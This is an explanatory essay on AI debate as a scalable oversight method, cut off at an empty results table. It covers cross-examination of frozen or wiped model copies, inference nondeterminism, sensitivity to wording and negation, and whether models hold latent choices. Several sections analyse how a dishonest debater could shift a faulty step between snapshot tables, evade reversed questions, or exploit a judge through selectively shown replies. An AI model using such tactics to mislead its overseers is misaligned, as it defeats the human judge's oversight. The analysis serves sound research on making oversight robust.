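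### A game that may never settle

The dishonest debater needs its copies to agree with it and with each other, so that its opponent has no contradiction to show. It also benefits if the opponent cannot predict their answers. But the opponent is a copy too, so it can use any reasoning that helps the dishonest side coordinate. Barnes and Christiano think the resulting game has no equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of strategies, at least one side could do better by changing its own.

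Rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two illustrates this. All four players are copies of each other, and teammates must make the same move or lose. Teammates can't coordinate without the other team knowing. In the ordinary game, picking at random is an equilibrium strategy. Here, teammates who each pick at random match only a third of the time. A team that always plays rock beats them in seven games out of nine on average and loses one. But always playing rock loses to always playing paper, which loses to always playing scissors, which loses to always playing rock.

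Mixing the moves in other proportions doesn't help, because whatever one team does, the other has a reply that wins more often than it loses. The teams can't both be ahead, so at least one always has a reason to change its strategy.

This reasoning assumes that teammates change strategy together. If only one player can change at a time, the game does have an equilibrium, because no single player gains by switching when all four pick at random. Joint changes are more realistic for AI debaters, because a change to the shared weights changes every copy. Barnes and Christiano worry that training in such a game could produce strange or unstable behaviour.

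In the long-computation argument, the honest debater decides which half to attack by consulting its opponent's table, much as a team in this game might play paper because it knows that the other team plays rock. In the case that Barnes and Christiano work through, this gives the honest debater a winning reply to each dishonest strategy, but it doesn't give it a single plan that works against all of them without knowledge of the table.

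### Writing the computation out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, do ask for a single plan. They point out that the earlier theory gives both debaters unlimited computing power, which leaves open whether a real model could carry out the honest side. Under their definition, a debate protocol must come with one honest strategy that runs in limited time and beats every opponent, including an opponent with unlimited time. (When chance is involved, it only has to win more often than not.)

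Their Definition 5.2 describes debate with cross-examination. Both debaters and the verifier may question "independent, non-communicating copies" of either debater, and the verifier may read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it. For a computation of $T$ steps with a fixed answer to every human judgement, the protocol is short:

1. Debater A writes out the whole computation.
2. Debater B points to a step that A has supposedly got wrong and to the earlier bits on which the step depends.
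3. The verifier reads those bits and checks the step, asking for at most one human judgement. A wins if the step is correct, and B wins if it isn't.

If A's conclusion is false, at least one of the written steps is wrong, and B can find it by running the computation. There is no error for B to find if A has written out a correct computation.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol without cross-examination, the verifier's time grows with $S \log T$, where $S$ is the memory the computation uses and $T$ is the number of steps it takes. Cross-examination reduces this to $l \log T$, where $l$ is the length of a question to the human. For a computation of about a million steps with $S = 10{,}000$ and $l = 100$, the two expressions come to about 200,000 and 2,000, ignoring constant factors.

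In this protocol, the verifier saves work by reading only parts of the written computation. That computation serves as the fixed table, so nobody questions a copy. A has to finish it before B names a step, so A can't adapt it to the challenge. Babai and colleagues likewise compare an oracle to a very long proof that a verifier can check quickly. A copy is needed only when the table is too long to write down, as it is with $2^n$ steps. The protocol covers computations that A can write out in full, so it doesn't prove the claim about NEXP.

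A computation that takes an AI system few steps may be far too long to write out in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about the same research, considers letting A write a short version and expand only the step that B disputes. But A could then split a problem into parts so that exactly one of the answers is wrong and neither debater knows which, so B can't tell which step to dispute. Questioning a copy of A wouldn't necessarily help, because the copy doesn't know either and could give the same wrong answer as A every time.

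Brown-Cohen and colleagues do have copies answer questions in another protocol, for human judgements that vary. Suppose debater A is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and people might disagree about whether one study has a clear flaw. A estimates that a human would say "yes" with probability 3/4. To continue the computation, the debaters then need to draw a "yes" or "no" at those odds, and neither should be able to steer the result.

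A therefore asks a copy of B for a random number between 0 and 1, and B asks a copy of A for another. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If one of the numbers is evenly distributed and independent of the other, the combined number is also. Here it is below A's estimate of 0.75, so the answer is "yes". If B thinks the estimate is wrong, B can stop the debate, and the verifier compares the estimate with the answers of real human raters.

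In this proof, a copy supplies an unpredictable number and doesn't answer for a claim. A copy that reliably gave the number the live debater would give would be less useful, because the live debater could foresee that number. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised the theorem in Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer, they replaced the copies with an outside source of randomness.

### Removing the debate from the context

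Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to get independent copies of a language model. One is to run several copies. The other, which they consider more efficient, is to question the same model "with any previous messages in the debate removed from the context". This produces a wiped copy. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind described a similar kind of cross-examination, in which a debater erases its opponent's memory of the debate and asks whether some proposition is true. The answer then goes back into the debate, where contradicting it carries a penalty. The 2020 rule for ambiguous claims uses a snapshot copy instead.

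| Where the copy appears | What remains of the debate in its context | Use of its reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 rule for ambiguous claims | everything up to the claim | choosing a line of attack, and evidence for the judge |
| 2020 long-computation argument | only the start of the game | exposing a contradiction over one bit |
| Written-out computation | no copy answers | none |
| Drawing a random result | no earlier messages | one of two numbers to add |

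Wiping a copy removes almost everything it shared with the live debater except the weights. If its reply still counts as the live debater's, the weights must be what makes them one speaker. The snapshot rule instead identifies the speaker by its context. It restores the text the debater had when it made the claim, because the same weights with a different text might be answering for another debater. A snapshot copy needs the same weights too, but other debaters also run on them, so the weights don't identify which debater is answering.

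Treating the weights as the speaker does not distinguish the debaters if both use the same weights. A wiped copy of A with only the question in its context is identical to a wiped copy of B, so its answer commits both debaters or neither. Keeping the instruction about which side to defend would tell the copies apart, but then part of the context is identifying the speaker. Without that instruction, the copy has no side to defend. If people could trust such a copy to tell the truth, they could ask it the original question and skip the debate.

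For the long-computation argument, a wiped copy clearly works better than a snapshot. A snapshot from round 3 has a record of which halves the honest debater attacked in rounds 1 and 2, and it can fit its answers to them. Each round's snapshot therefore has its own table, and the dishonest debater can move the faulty step from one table to the next. A snapshot taken at the very start prevents this, but it does the same job as a wiped copy because it has no earlier debate to remember.

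Wiping the debate from a copy's memory also does little harm here, because a question about bit 3 of state 500,000 means the same thing without the debate. A question about "the iceberg's displacement" may depend on the debate for its meaning, and experiments would need to measure how much the two kinds of copy differ on such questions.

### Which kind of answering the theorem needs

The NEXP argument works only if the copy's reply binds the live debater. If the judge treated a mismatch as a disagreement between two speakers, the live debater could say that bit 3 is 0 whatever its copies said, and the faulty step would pass. The argument assumes a rule that penalizes the debater for a mismatch. It shows what a judge can achieve by holding a debater to its copy's answers, but gives no separate reason to think that the copy and the debater are one speaker.

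The argument needs a copy to predict its live debater only when that debater is honest. An honest debater's copies must give the same bits as the live debater, or the examiner can show a contradiction. They can do this because each bit has one correct value, so even two unrelated models would agree if both computed it correctly. A dishonest debater loses whether or not its copy predicts it. If the two give the same bits, the judge sees that the step breaks the rule, and if they differ, the honest debater can show the contradiction. The honest debater must also predict the dishonest debater's copy, but it can do so even when that copy disagrees with the dishonest live debater.

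Each question names a step and a bit, so the copy never has to interpret a claim or work out what the debater meant by its vague description of state B. The contradiction would be just as useful to the honest debater if that description had never referred to any particular state.

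## One frozen debater asked the same thing many times and in other words

The long-computation argument treats a frozen copy's answers as a fixed table, with one majority answer for each question. A real copy can answer the same question differently on two runs with the same weights and context, and its majority answer can change when somebody rewords the question. This affects the 2020 rule because an examiner may ask a copy the same thing ten times and show the judge only one reply.

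### The same question at temperature zero

Sampling is the most obvious reason for answers to differ. The organisers can switch it off by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the token (the word or part of a word) with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Repeated runs should then give identical replies, but on a shared server they often differ.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, reports an experiment on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The model was given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and each reply was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued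 with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The cause is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

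A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the order in which its software adds numbers depends on the size of the batch. The last digits of a copy's scores can therefore depend on how busy the server is. This usually doesn't change the text, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a tiny change can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores. The copy then continues from a different text, so later differences can be much larger.

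People often blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. He's article rejects this explanation for ordinary language models. Repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave identical results, and only a change in the batch altered them. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) takes up this account and separates the randomness of sampling from the effect of the batch. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small check that ran one prompt on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, under five batch conditions. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the reply diverged at token 58 from the one produced when the prompt ran alone. The batches of 32 and 128 and a mixed batch of 128 made no difference. Because the check used only one prompt, it shows that the effect can happen but not how often.

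He replaced the low-level routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 Feynman replies were then identical. The new routines are slower. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, the time for 1,000 short replies rose from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% after building such routines into SGLang, a program for running models on servers. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, a starting number that makes the random draws repeatable at temperatures above zero. A seed alone may not be enough, because the scores used in those draws can still vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that even greedy decoding can produce different replies despite a fixed seed.

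In a debate, repeatable runs would let the organisers check that a quoted reply came from the copy. To see how much the copy's answers vary, they would need to run it with different seeds, since runs with the same seed give the same reply.

Batch effects are probably a minor problem for short answers. The 2020 rule limits a copy's reply to 200 characters, or roughly 50 tokens of English, and both of the differences above appeared after that many tokens. A copy that writes private reasoning before it answers has many more chances to diverge. Even then, replies with different wording can agree. Queens is part of New York City, so a judge who saw both versions of Feynman's birthplace would find no contradiction.

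Temperature zero also hides how divided a copy's answers are, which the examiner may want to know. If a copy is split 51 to 49 between two meanings of a phrase, greedy decoding can return the same meaning every time, and it may even be the less common one. Suppose a copy asked about the iceberg's displacement begins its reply with "Only" 40% of the time, "Both" 35% and "Ice", followed by "and air", 25%. Greedy decoding always answers "Only the ice", although 60% of sampled replies would include the air. *Writeup* bases the honest debater's line of attack on the copy's most common answer, which in this case only sampling would reveal.

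### Ten tries and one reply to show

With sampling on, suppose an honest debater's copy gives its usual answer with probability $p$ and a contrary one otherwise. If the runs are independent, the probability that ten of them include at least one contrary answer is

$$1 - p^{10}$$

At $p = 0.95$ this is about 40%. A debater split evenly between two answers will almost certainly give both.

| How often the copy gives its usual answer | Both answers appear in ten runs | Each answer appears at least three times |
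|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 89% |
| 95% | 40% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 1% | under 0.001% |

The 2020 rule lets the examiner show one reply, so the middle column gives the risk to an honest debater from a single question. The risk grows with more questions. If the examiner asks ten separate questions ten times each, a copy that is 99% reliable on every question will give at least one contrary answer 63% of the time. To keep the risk on a single question to 1%, the copy has to be 99.9% reliable.

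Suppose the judge starts out thinking the debater is equally likely to be 95% consistent or evenly split. An examiner with ten tries can find at least one reply that contradicts the live debater 40% of the time if the debater is 95% consistent, and 99.9% of the time if it is evenly split. Finding one is therefore about 2.5 times as likely if the debater is evenly split, and should raise the judge's probability of an even split from 50% to 71%.

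Now suppose the judge also sees the other nine replies, and all nine agree with the live debater. A 95% consistent copy gives exactly one contrary answer in ten about 32% of the time, and an evenly split copy does so about 1% of the time. The evidence now favours "consistent" by about 32 to 1. The judge should therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same contrary reply, depending on whether the examiner has to show the other nine.

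A judge who sees every reply can still detect an evenly split debater. Five replies each way would favour "evenly split" over "95% consistent" by about 4,000 to 1. If the judge called a debater inconsistent only when each answer appeared at least three times in ten replies, the judge would catch the evenly split debater 89% of the time and accuse the 95% consistent one about once in 87 tries.

Ten replies of 200 characters would take the judge far longer to read than a 250-character argument. The transcript could give a count instead, such as "only the ice: 9, ice and air: 1". Somebody would then have to sort the replies by meaning, and the debaters might argue about the sorting.

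### Comparing a copy with the live debater

Repeated questions can also test whether a frozen copy predicts the live debater. Suppose the organisers put a yes-or-no question to ten copies frozen at round 2 and to ten runs of the live debater with the whole debate in its context. Nine of the frozen copies say "yes", but only two of the live runs do.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap this large if the later debate made no difference. There are 11 "yes" replies among the 20. If the two groups were really alike, those 11 could fall anywhere, and there are 167,960 ways to place them. In 460 of them, at least nine land among the snapshots, and in another 460 at least nine land among the runs of the live debater. The two-sided probability is therefore

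$$\frac{920}{167{,}960} \approx 0.0055$$

or about one in 180. It would be reasonable to conclude that something in the later debate changed the answer. The test can't tell whether the debater is dodging an attack or has learned something from its opponent, so a judge would still need to read what happened in between.

Ten runs are too few to detect smaller changes. If nine of ten snapshots and six of ten runs of the live debater answer "yes", the probability of a gap at least that large by chance is about 0.30, so the result is almost no evidence of a change. The same proportions in groups of 100 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If an examiner tries 20 questions and reports only the most striking result, the chance of finding a gap whose probability is only 0.0055 rises to as much as 10% even when nothing has changed, so the judge needs to know how many questions the examiner tried.

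These rates also explain how much a teammate could learn in the team version of cross-examination, where A\* sees one answer from B and one from B\* and guesses which is which. If B\* says "yes" with probability $p$ and B with a lower probability $q$, and A\* knows that B\* is the likelier to say "yes", the best guess is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - q}{2}$$

If the debater says "yes" 90% of the time at one moment and 20% at the other, the best guess about which moment an answer came from is right 85% of the time. If it says "yes" 95% of the time at both moments, the best guess is right only 50% of the time, despite the occasional "no". The comparison detects a change between the two moments and is unaffected by noise that is the same at both, whereas a hand-picked contradiction can come from noise alone.

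### The same question in other words

An examiner can reword a question as well as repeat it. Researchers usually study the effect of wording with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with known answers. They vary the wording of the instructions or the question and measure how the model's accuracy changes.

When a model's score changes with the wording of its instructions, part of the change can come from the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under a common automatic method that compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options. The standard deviation across the 12 versions was 28 percentage points, but it fell to half a point when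 another language model read Gemma-2's written answers and judged whether they were correct. The automatic method had been marking down correct answers that didn't come in the expected form.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording is an artefact of evaluation. This is good news for anyone comparing average scores, but cross-examination depends on individual answers, and a new wording can make one answer wrong and another right without changing the average.

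In their check against human readers, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions. On 220 of the 300 questions (73%), every version led to the same verdict. On the other 27%, some versions led to a right answer and others to a wrong one. The share with full agreement ranged from 52% on a set of hard science questions to 88% on a set of short factual ones. The models used greedy decoding, so ordinary sampling can't explain the differences. The 73% figure may overstate consistency, because 12 wrong answers count as agreement even if they contradict one another.

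Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured this kind of instability in newer models as well. They call the result of each question under each wording $Y$, which is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and split its variance in two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{between wordings}}$$

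Here $D$ stands for the question and $P$ for the wording. Imagine a model that gets one question right in every wording and another wrong in every wording. It scores 50%, and all of the variance is between questions. A second model also scores 50%, but it gets both questions right in half of the wordings. All of its variance is between wordings, and its copies would contradict one another under cross-examination.

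By this measure, changes to the prompt accounted for about half of the variance in most open models and over a quarter in the commercial ones. The changes included typing errors and stray punctuation as well as paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues treat these shares as upper limits because they ran each test once, and some of the variation may be noise that would have appeared even if the prompt had stayed the same.

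Paraphrasing lowered scores less than typing errors did. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 percentage points under the worst word-level change and 0.4 under the worst paraphrase. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 9.3 and 5.7 points. A language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions tidier and easier, whereas an opponent would look for wordings that make a copy fail.

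Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering raised its accuracy but made it only slightly less sensitive to wording. Under the most damaging changes to words, its average loss fell from 2.8 to 2.4 points. A debater's private reasoning may therefore reduce its errors but do little to keep its copies in agreement.

In a debate, the examiner chooses the wording of a question and then which reply to show. Wording can also spoil the comparison between a frozen copy and the live debater. The same copy could say "yes" nine times out of ten to one version of a question and two times out of ten to another. Fisher's test would give the same p-value of 0.0055, although nothing about the debate had changed. The copy and the live debater therefore need to be asked the question in exactly the same words, preferably in several versions that are each put to both.

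### Abstruse questions and reversed questions

A commenter on *Writeup* proposed letting A win whenever B and B\* disagreed on a yes-or-no question, but also pointed out a weakness in the idea. A could ask something so abstruse and so irrelevant to the debate that an honest B and B\* might well disagree, such as a more sophisticated version of "if a tree falls in the forest".

If B and B\* each say "yes" with probability $p$, they disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is about 2% when $p = 0.99$ and 50% when $p = 0.5$. Frozen copies make it easier to catch an honest debater in an inconsistency, because an evenly split copy asked ten times gives both answers 99.8% of the time. High average consistency does little to protect the debater, because the examiner chooses the question. An honest debater might be perfectly consistent on 90% of possible questions and evenly split on the rest,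 for an average of 95%. A random question would be unlikely to expose any inconsistency, but the examiner can pick one on which the debater is evenly split.

The original rule handles this better than the commenter's version because a difference between answers doesn't automatically win the debate. The judge sees the question and can ask what depends on it. If nothing in the honest debater's argument relies on the answer, a contradiction about it is weak evidence of lying. Allowing "it depends" as an answer would also help, but a dishonest debater could use it to avoid committing to a claim.

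Another commenter replied that the yes-or-no version had a bigger weakness, because B and B\* could always say "yes" and never disagree, whatever they had meant. The commenter suggested reversing the question at random, so that one partner is asked whether B thinks the animal is a dog and the other whether B thinks it is *not* a dog. Two "yes" answers would then contradict each other. This works only if the partners can't tell which version is reversed, and it restricts A to questions that are easy to reverse.

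The first commenter answered that A also uses the replies to advance the argument, so A can word the question to make a "yes" useful to A. In the iceberg debate, A could ask whether "displacement" means only the ice. A debater that always says "yes" to avoid contradiction has then accepted that meaning, and A can attack the step that fails under it.

The commenters were discussing human partners. For a language model, the organisers could ask five copies whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, and another five whether it excludes 5. But models have their own biases with yes-or-no questions and negation.

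Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. In English, German and Polish, the models leaned towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found that the preferred answer depends on the model. They tested 29 models, most of them open, on simple inferences. For example, if Savir is probably going to be at the party, is it true that he might be there? In the reversed version, they asked whether it is false that he might be there.

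A model that always says "yes" is right whenever "yes" is the correct answer and wrong otherwise. Its average accuracy can look respectable, so Hasan and colleagues scored each model by its accuracy on "yes" questions or "no" questions, whichever was lower. A model that always says "yes" therefore scores zero. Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance. Accuracy also varied with how a question expressed its negation, by up to 64 percentage points between questions that meant the same thing. "Is it incorrect that" and "Is it not correct that" are logically equivalent, but English speakers often use "Is it not" to invite a "yes".

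Older models could fail even on plain facts. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment in which LLaMA-2 70b answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. More recent models still overlook negation in some settings. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues inserted a "not" into questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models they tested repeated the original answer, here "Madrid", in 37% to 71% of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40%. The open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

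These are odd questions with many correct answers, so the rates may not carry over to questions about what a debater meant. If they did, an honest copy with a 40% chance of overlooking the reversal each time would answer all five reversed questions correctly only 8% of the time. Its confidence in the original answer might lower that figure further.

| Copy being questioned | "Does it include 5?" (five runs) | "Does it exclude 5?" (five runs) |
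|---|---|---|
| Takes 5 as included and reads both questions correctly | five "yes" | five "no" |
| Says "yes" to everything | five "yes" | five "yes" |
| Takes 5 as included but overlooks the reversal | five "yes" | five "yes" |

The replies alone can't distinguish between the last two rows. The organisers could add control questions about something the transcript settles, and reverse them in the same way. A copy that answers both versions of the controls correctly but says "yes" to both versions of the disputed question is more likely to be evading. A copy that also fails the controls probably has a problem with reversed questions in general.

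It may be easier to avoid "yes" and "no". The iceberg question in *Writeup* has the copy choose between "ice and air" and "only ice", and half of the copies could get those options in the opposite order. This isn't foolproof either, since Romanou and colleagues cite earlier work in which the order of multiple-choice options affected models' performance. But if the copies favoured whichever option came first, the two groups would give different answers, and the organisers could see this without relying on the copies to interpret a negation.

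### What one reply, a majority and a full count can support

A reply that the examiner has picked shows only that the copy can produce it. That may be enough to choose a line of attack, but it is a poor basis for a penalty unless honest copies hardly ever give stray answers. A single reply drawn at random is better evidence than one picked from ten. On a single try, a 95% consistent copy contradicts the live debater 5% of the time and an evenly split copy does so 50% of the time, so a contradiction is 10 times as likely from the evenly split copy. If the examiner has ten tries and can pick any reply, finding a contradiction is only 2.5 times as likely with the evenly split copy.

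Holding a debater to its copy's majority answer protects an honest debater from nearly all sampling noise. If the copy gives its usual answer 95% of the time, that answer fails to win a majority of ten runs only about once in 16,000 tries. But a majority can also make an unsettled claim look settled. A copy split evenly between two answers will give one of them six or more times in ten runs about three-quarters of the time, and the next ten runs may favor the other. If the claim's meaning is defined as the copy's usual answer, ten runs won't always find it, and rewording the question may change the majority.

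The full count lets the judge tell a 6–4 split from a 10–0 one and compare the copy with the live debater. It is the best of these for deciding whether the copy *predicts* the live debater, provided both answered the same versions of the question. It is weaker evidence of whether the copy *interprets* the claim correctly, since a wiped copy that never saw the round 1 convention about ranges could misread "between 5 and 10" all ten times, however the question was worded.

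## A guessing game in which the model may have nothing in mind

Counting a frozen copy's replies can show that it is split between two meanings of a claim, but not whether the claim had a meaning before anybody asked. The same problem comes up in twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with up to twenty yes-or-no questions. When a language model answers the questions, it may reply sensibly to every one without having an object in mind.

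### Asking for the object twice

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a person who plays this game with a chatbot, gives up and asks what the object was. The model names something that fits all its earlier answers. The person then has the model generate that reply again, and it sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. For example, if the model has said that the object is metal, belongs in a kitchen and is smaller than a shoebox, it might answer "a fork" the first time and "a corkscrew" the second.

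Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the model never settled on an object. Each answer ruled out some objects, and the final reply picked one of those that remained. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares this to a "surprise version" described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which no object exists at the start and the questions gradually produce one.

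A snapshot copy's answer is also a regenerated reply, since it is sampled anew from the same weights and context. So a copy that explains what "the iceberg's displacement" meant may be choosing a meaning at that moment, and another continuation could choose the other meaning. In that case neither answer would be a lie, because the debater had not chosen a meaning earlier.

Shanahan and colleagues base their argument on how models generate text and don't report counted trials. A single changed answer is weak evidence, because sampling noise could lead a model to name the wrong object even when the right one is written in its context.

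### Adding up the "yes" rates

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ran a version of the game with countable results. They told a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, then inserted a scripted reply, as if from the model, saying that it had. They then asked whether it was a particular number, testing each number from 1 to 10 in separate conversations, with 200 trials per number.

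A player who has number $x$ in mind and answers honestly says "yes" to "is it $k$?" only when $x = k$. Therefore

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} \Pr(\text{"yes" to "is it } k\text{?"}) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \Pr(x = k) = 1$$

For example, a player who thinks of 7 in 60% of games and 3 in the other 40% has "yes" rates of 0.6 for 7, 0.4 for 3, and 0 for every other number.

Huang and colleagues tested 17 models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025. Eleven had sums below 0.05, and seven of those, including GPT-4.1, never said "yes". The published table gives o1-mini a sum of −0.005, presumably a misprint, since rates can't add up to less than zero. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64, Llama-3.1-8B 0.98, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o 1.085 and Llama-3.1-405B 1.195.

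A sum near zero rules out a model that has a number in mind and answers honestly, but not one that has a number and denies it, perhaps because it tends to answer "no" to any question. A sum near 1 doesn't prove that the model had a number, because a model that said "yes" at random one time in ten would also produce that sum.

GPT-4o's individual rates are more informative than their sum. It said "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. Every trial began with the same text, so if that text had fixed a number, the rate should have been near 100% for that number and near zero for the others. At temperature 0.1, the rate for 7 rose to 89.5%, which looks more like a fixed choice. But when Huang and colleagues changed the range at the original temperature, the rates summed to 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20. With three numbers, a sum above 2 means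 that the model said "yes" to each of them in some conversations.

The organisers of a debate could compute the same sum by asking separate snapshot copies whether "displacement" meant the ice, the ice and the air, or the water displaced by the weight of the ice. A sum near 3 would suggest that the copies accept whatever the examiner proposes. A sum near zero could mean that the copies are evading the question, or that the word had a meaning the examiner hadn't thought of.

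Huang and colleagues also played a long version of twenty questions, in which they asked for comparisons such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself within 250 questions in 173 of 200 games, and they take this as a sign that it had no object in mind. But when they told it the object at every step, it still contradicted itself in 158 of 200 games. Contradictions in a long exchange are therefore poor evidence that the model had no object in mind at the start.

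Consistent answers can also mislead. In a number trick from the same study, the model thinks of four numbers, then shuffles and removes them in a series of steps. If it follows the steps, the last number left always equals one it set aside earlier. DeepSeek-R1 reported a matching pair in all 150 trials. But the replies before the final question were scripted, so the model could have picked four numbers after that question and worked through the whole trick in its private reasoning. A debater's copy that reasons before it answers could likewise find a meaning that fits the whole transcript, whether or not the debater meant that when it wrote the claim.

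### When every run has the same text

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives a more general reason to doubt the hidden choice. With fixed weights, a model's internal state depends only on the text it has processed. Suppose a prompt tells the model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". After that reply, every run has the same text and so, apart from tiny rounding differences, the same state. If the model later reports 3 in one run and 7 in another, the difference arose when the software sampled the later reply, so the model can't already have chosen 3 in the first run and 7 in the second.

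To test this, Shkolnikov showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten options and measured the probability of each answer without sampling. When told to choose one secretly, the models spread the probability over the ten options. When the hidden instructions instead specified number 8 as the secret choice, the models put about 99.9% of the probability on that option. When Shkolnikov sampled an option from the model and added it to the context, the model favoured that option in about 99% of later branches.

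He also asked the models why they had chosen their option. They gave reasons for whichever option had been sampled, even though the context had contained no reason at the time. So a copy's plausible explanation of why a phrase meant one thing is little evidence that the debater had that meaning when it wrote the claim.

The argument doesn't rule out that the state all the runs share favours one answer so strongly that nearly every run gives it. *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) defines a thought as hidden information that influences the output and that the visible input doesn't fully determine. Such a preference wouldn't meet that definition, so a model that always picks rock in rock-paper-scissors merely has a habit.

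A habit is good enough for cross-examination. If the weights and the context reliably lead to one reading of a phrase, every snapshot copy starts with the same tendency, and the opponent can rely on the reply. A snapshot copy has an advantage over a person trying to remember what they meant, because it starts from the debater's state directly after writing the claim, so the question is the only new influence on its answer.

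### Answers that settle before they appear

There is evidence that models do sometimes settle on words before they write them. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) cites work showing that Claude plans rhyme words before it completes a line of poetry. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured how early this happens with yes-or-no answers. At each point in a response, they calculated how likely the model was to continue with a "yes" verdict and with a "no" verdict, and took the difference of the logarithms:

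$$\delta_t = \log \Pr(\text{"yes"} \mid \text{text so far}) - \log \Pr(\text{"no"} \mid \text{text so far})$$

By their definition, the model has committed at the first point where $\delta_t$ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, or roughly 88% to 12%, provided the favourite doesn't change again before the answer becomes readable. "Commit" here means having a stable preference between continuations and doesn't imply that the model has taken on a duty to defend anything.

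The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. The task was to judge whether the sum of four numbers was even, using a five-line template that ended in the verdict. In three versions of this task, the preference settled an average of 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict. In another task, which was to judge whether one sum was larger than another, the average was 31 tokens. The preference also settled early in two Qwen2.5 models and GLM-4-9B. In eight runs of the comparison task, Qwen3's preference settled early on a wrong answer, so the measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct.

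Some of this head start is unsurprising. In the even-or-odd task, the line before the verdict has to contain "even" or "odd", so a reader could also predict the verdict by then. These questions also have correct answers that the model can work out, whereas a secret number is arbitrary. And Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so they didn't test whether sampling could lead the same model to different answers. Their results make it plausible that a debater sometimes settles on a reading it hasn't stated, particularly when its calculation depends on that reading, but they don't show that telling a model to think of something makes it choose something.

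Organisers who can read a debater's probabilities could apply the same measure to a disputed phrase. They would take a snapshot copy from just after the claim, ask it whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5, and compare the probabilities of the two answers. A 90–10 split gives a difference of 2.2, which passes the threshold, and a 60–40 split gives 0.4. This avoids sampling noise, but the wording of the question could still change the result. It also measures how the copy would answer when asked, which may differ from the reading that produced the claim. The claim can provide separate evidence. A debater that counted two primes between 5 and 10 probably included 5, since 7 is the only other one.

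### A private note and what happens without it

Shanahan and colleagues mention an easy fix for twenty questions. The model could record its object in a monologue hidden from the other player, or encode it in the visible conversation. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a private record helps.

In the Hangman game, the model chooses a secret word and a program guesses letters. After four turns, the conversation is split into separate branches. In one branch, the model is asked to reveal the word. In each of the others, it is asked whether the word is one of five candidates that fit the game so far, including the one it revealed. The model passes if it hasn't given the word away earlier and says "yes" to the revealed word and "no" to the other four. A second game works the same way, with the model as a patient who has a secret illness. Each combination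 of model, game and type of memory was run 50 times at temperature 0.3.

| Model | Hangman, public transcript only | Hangman, private reasoning kept | Illness, public transcript only | Illness, private reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
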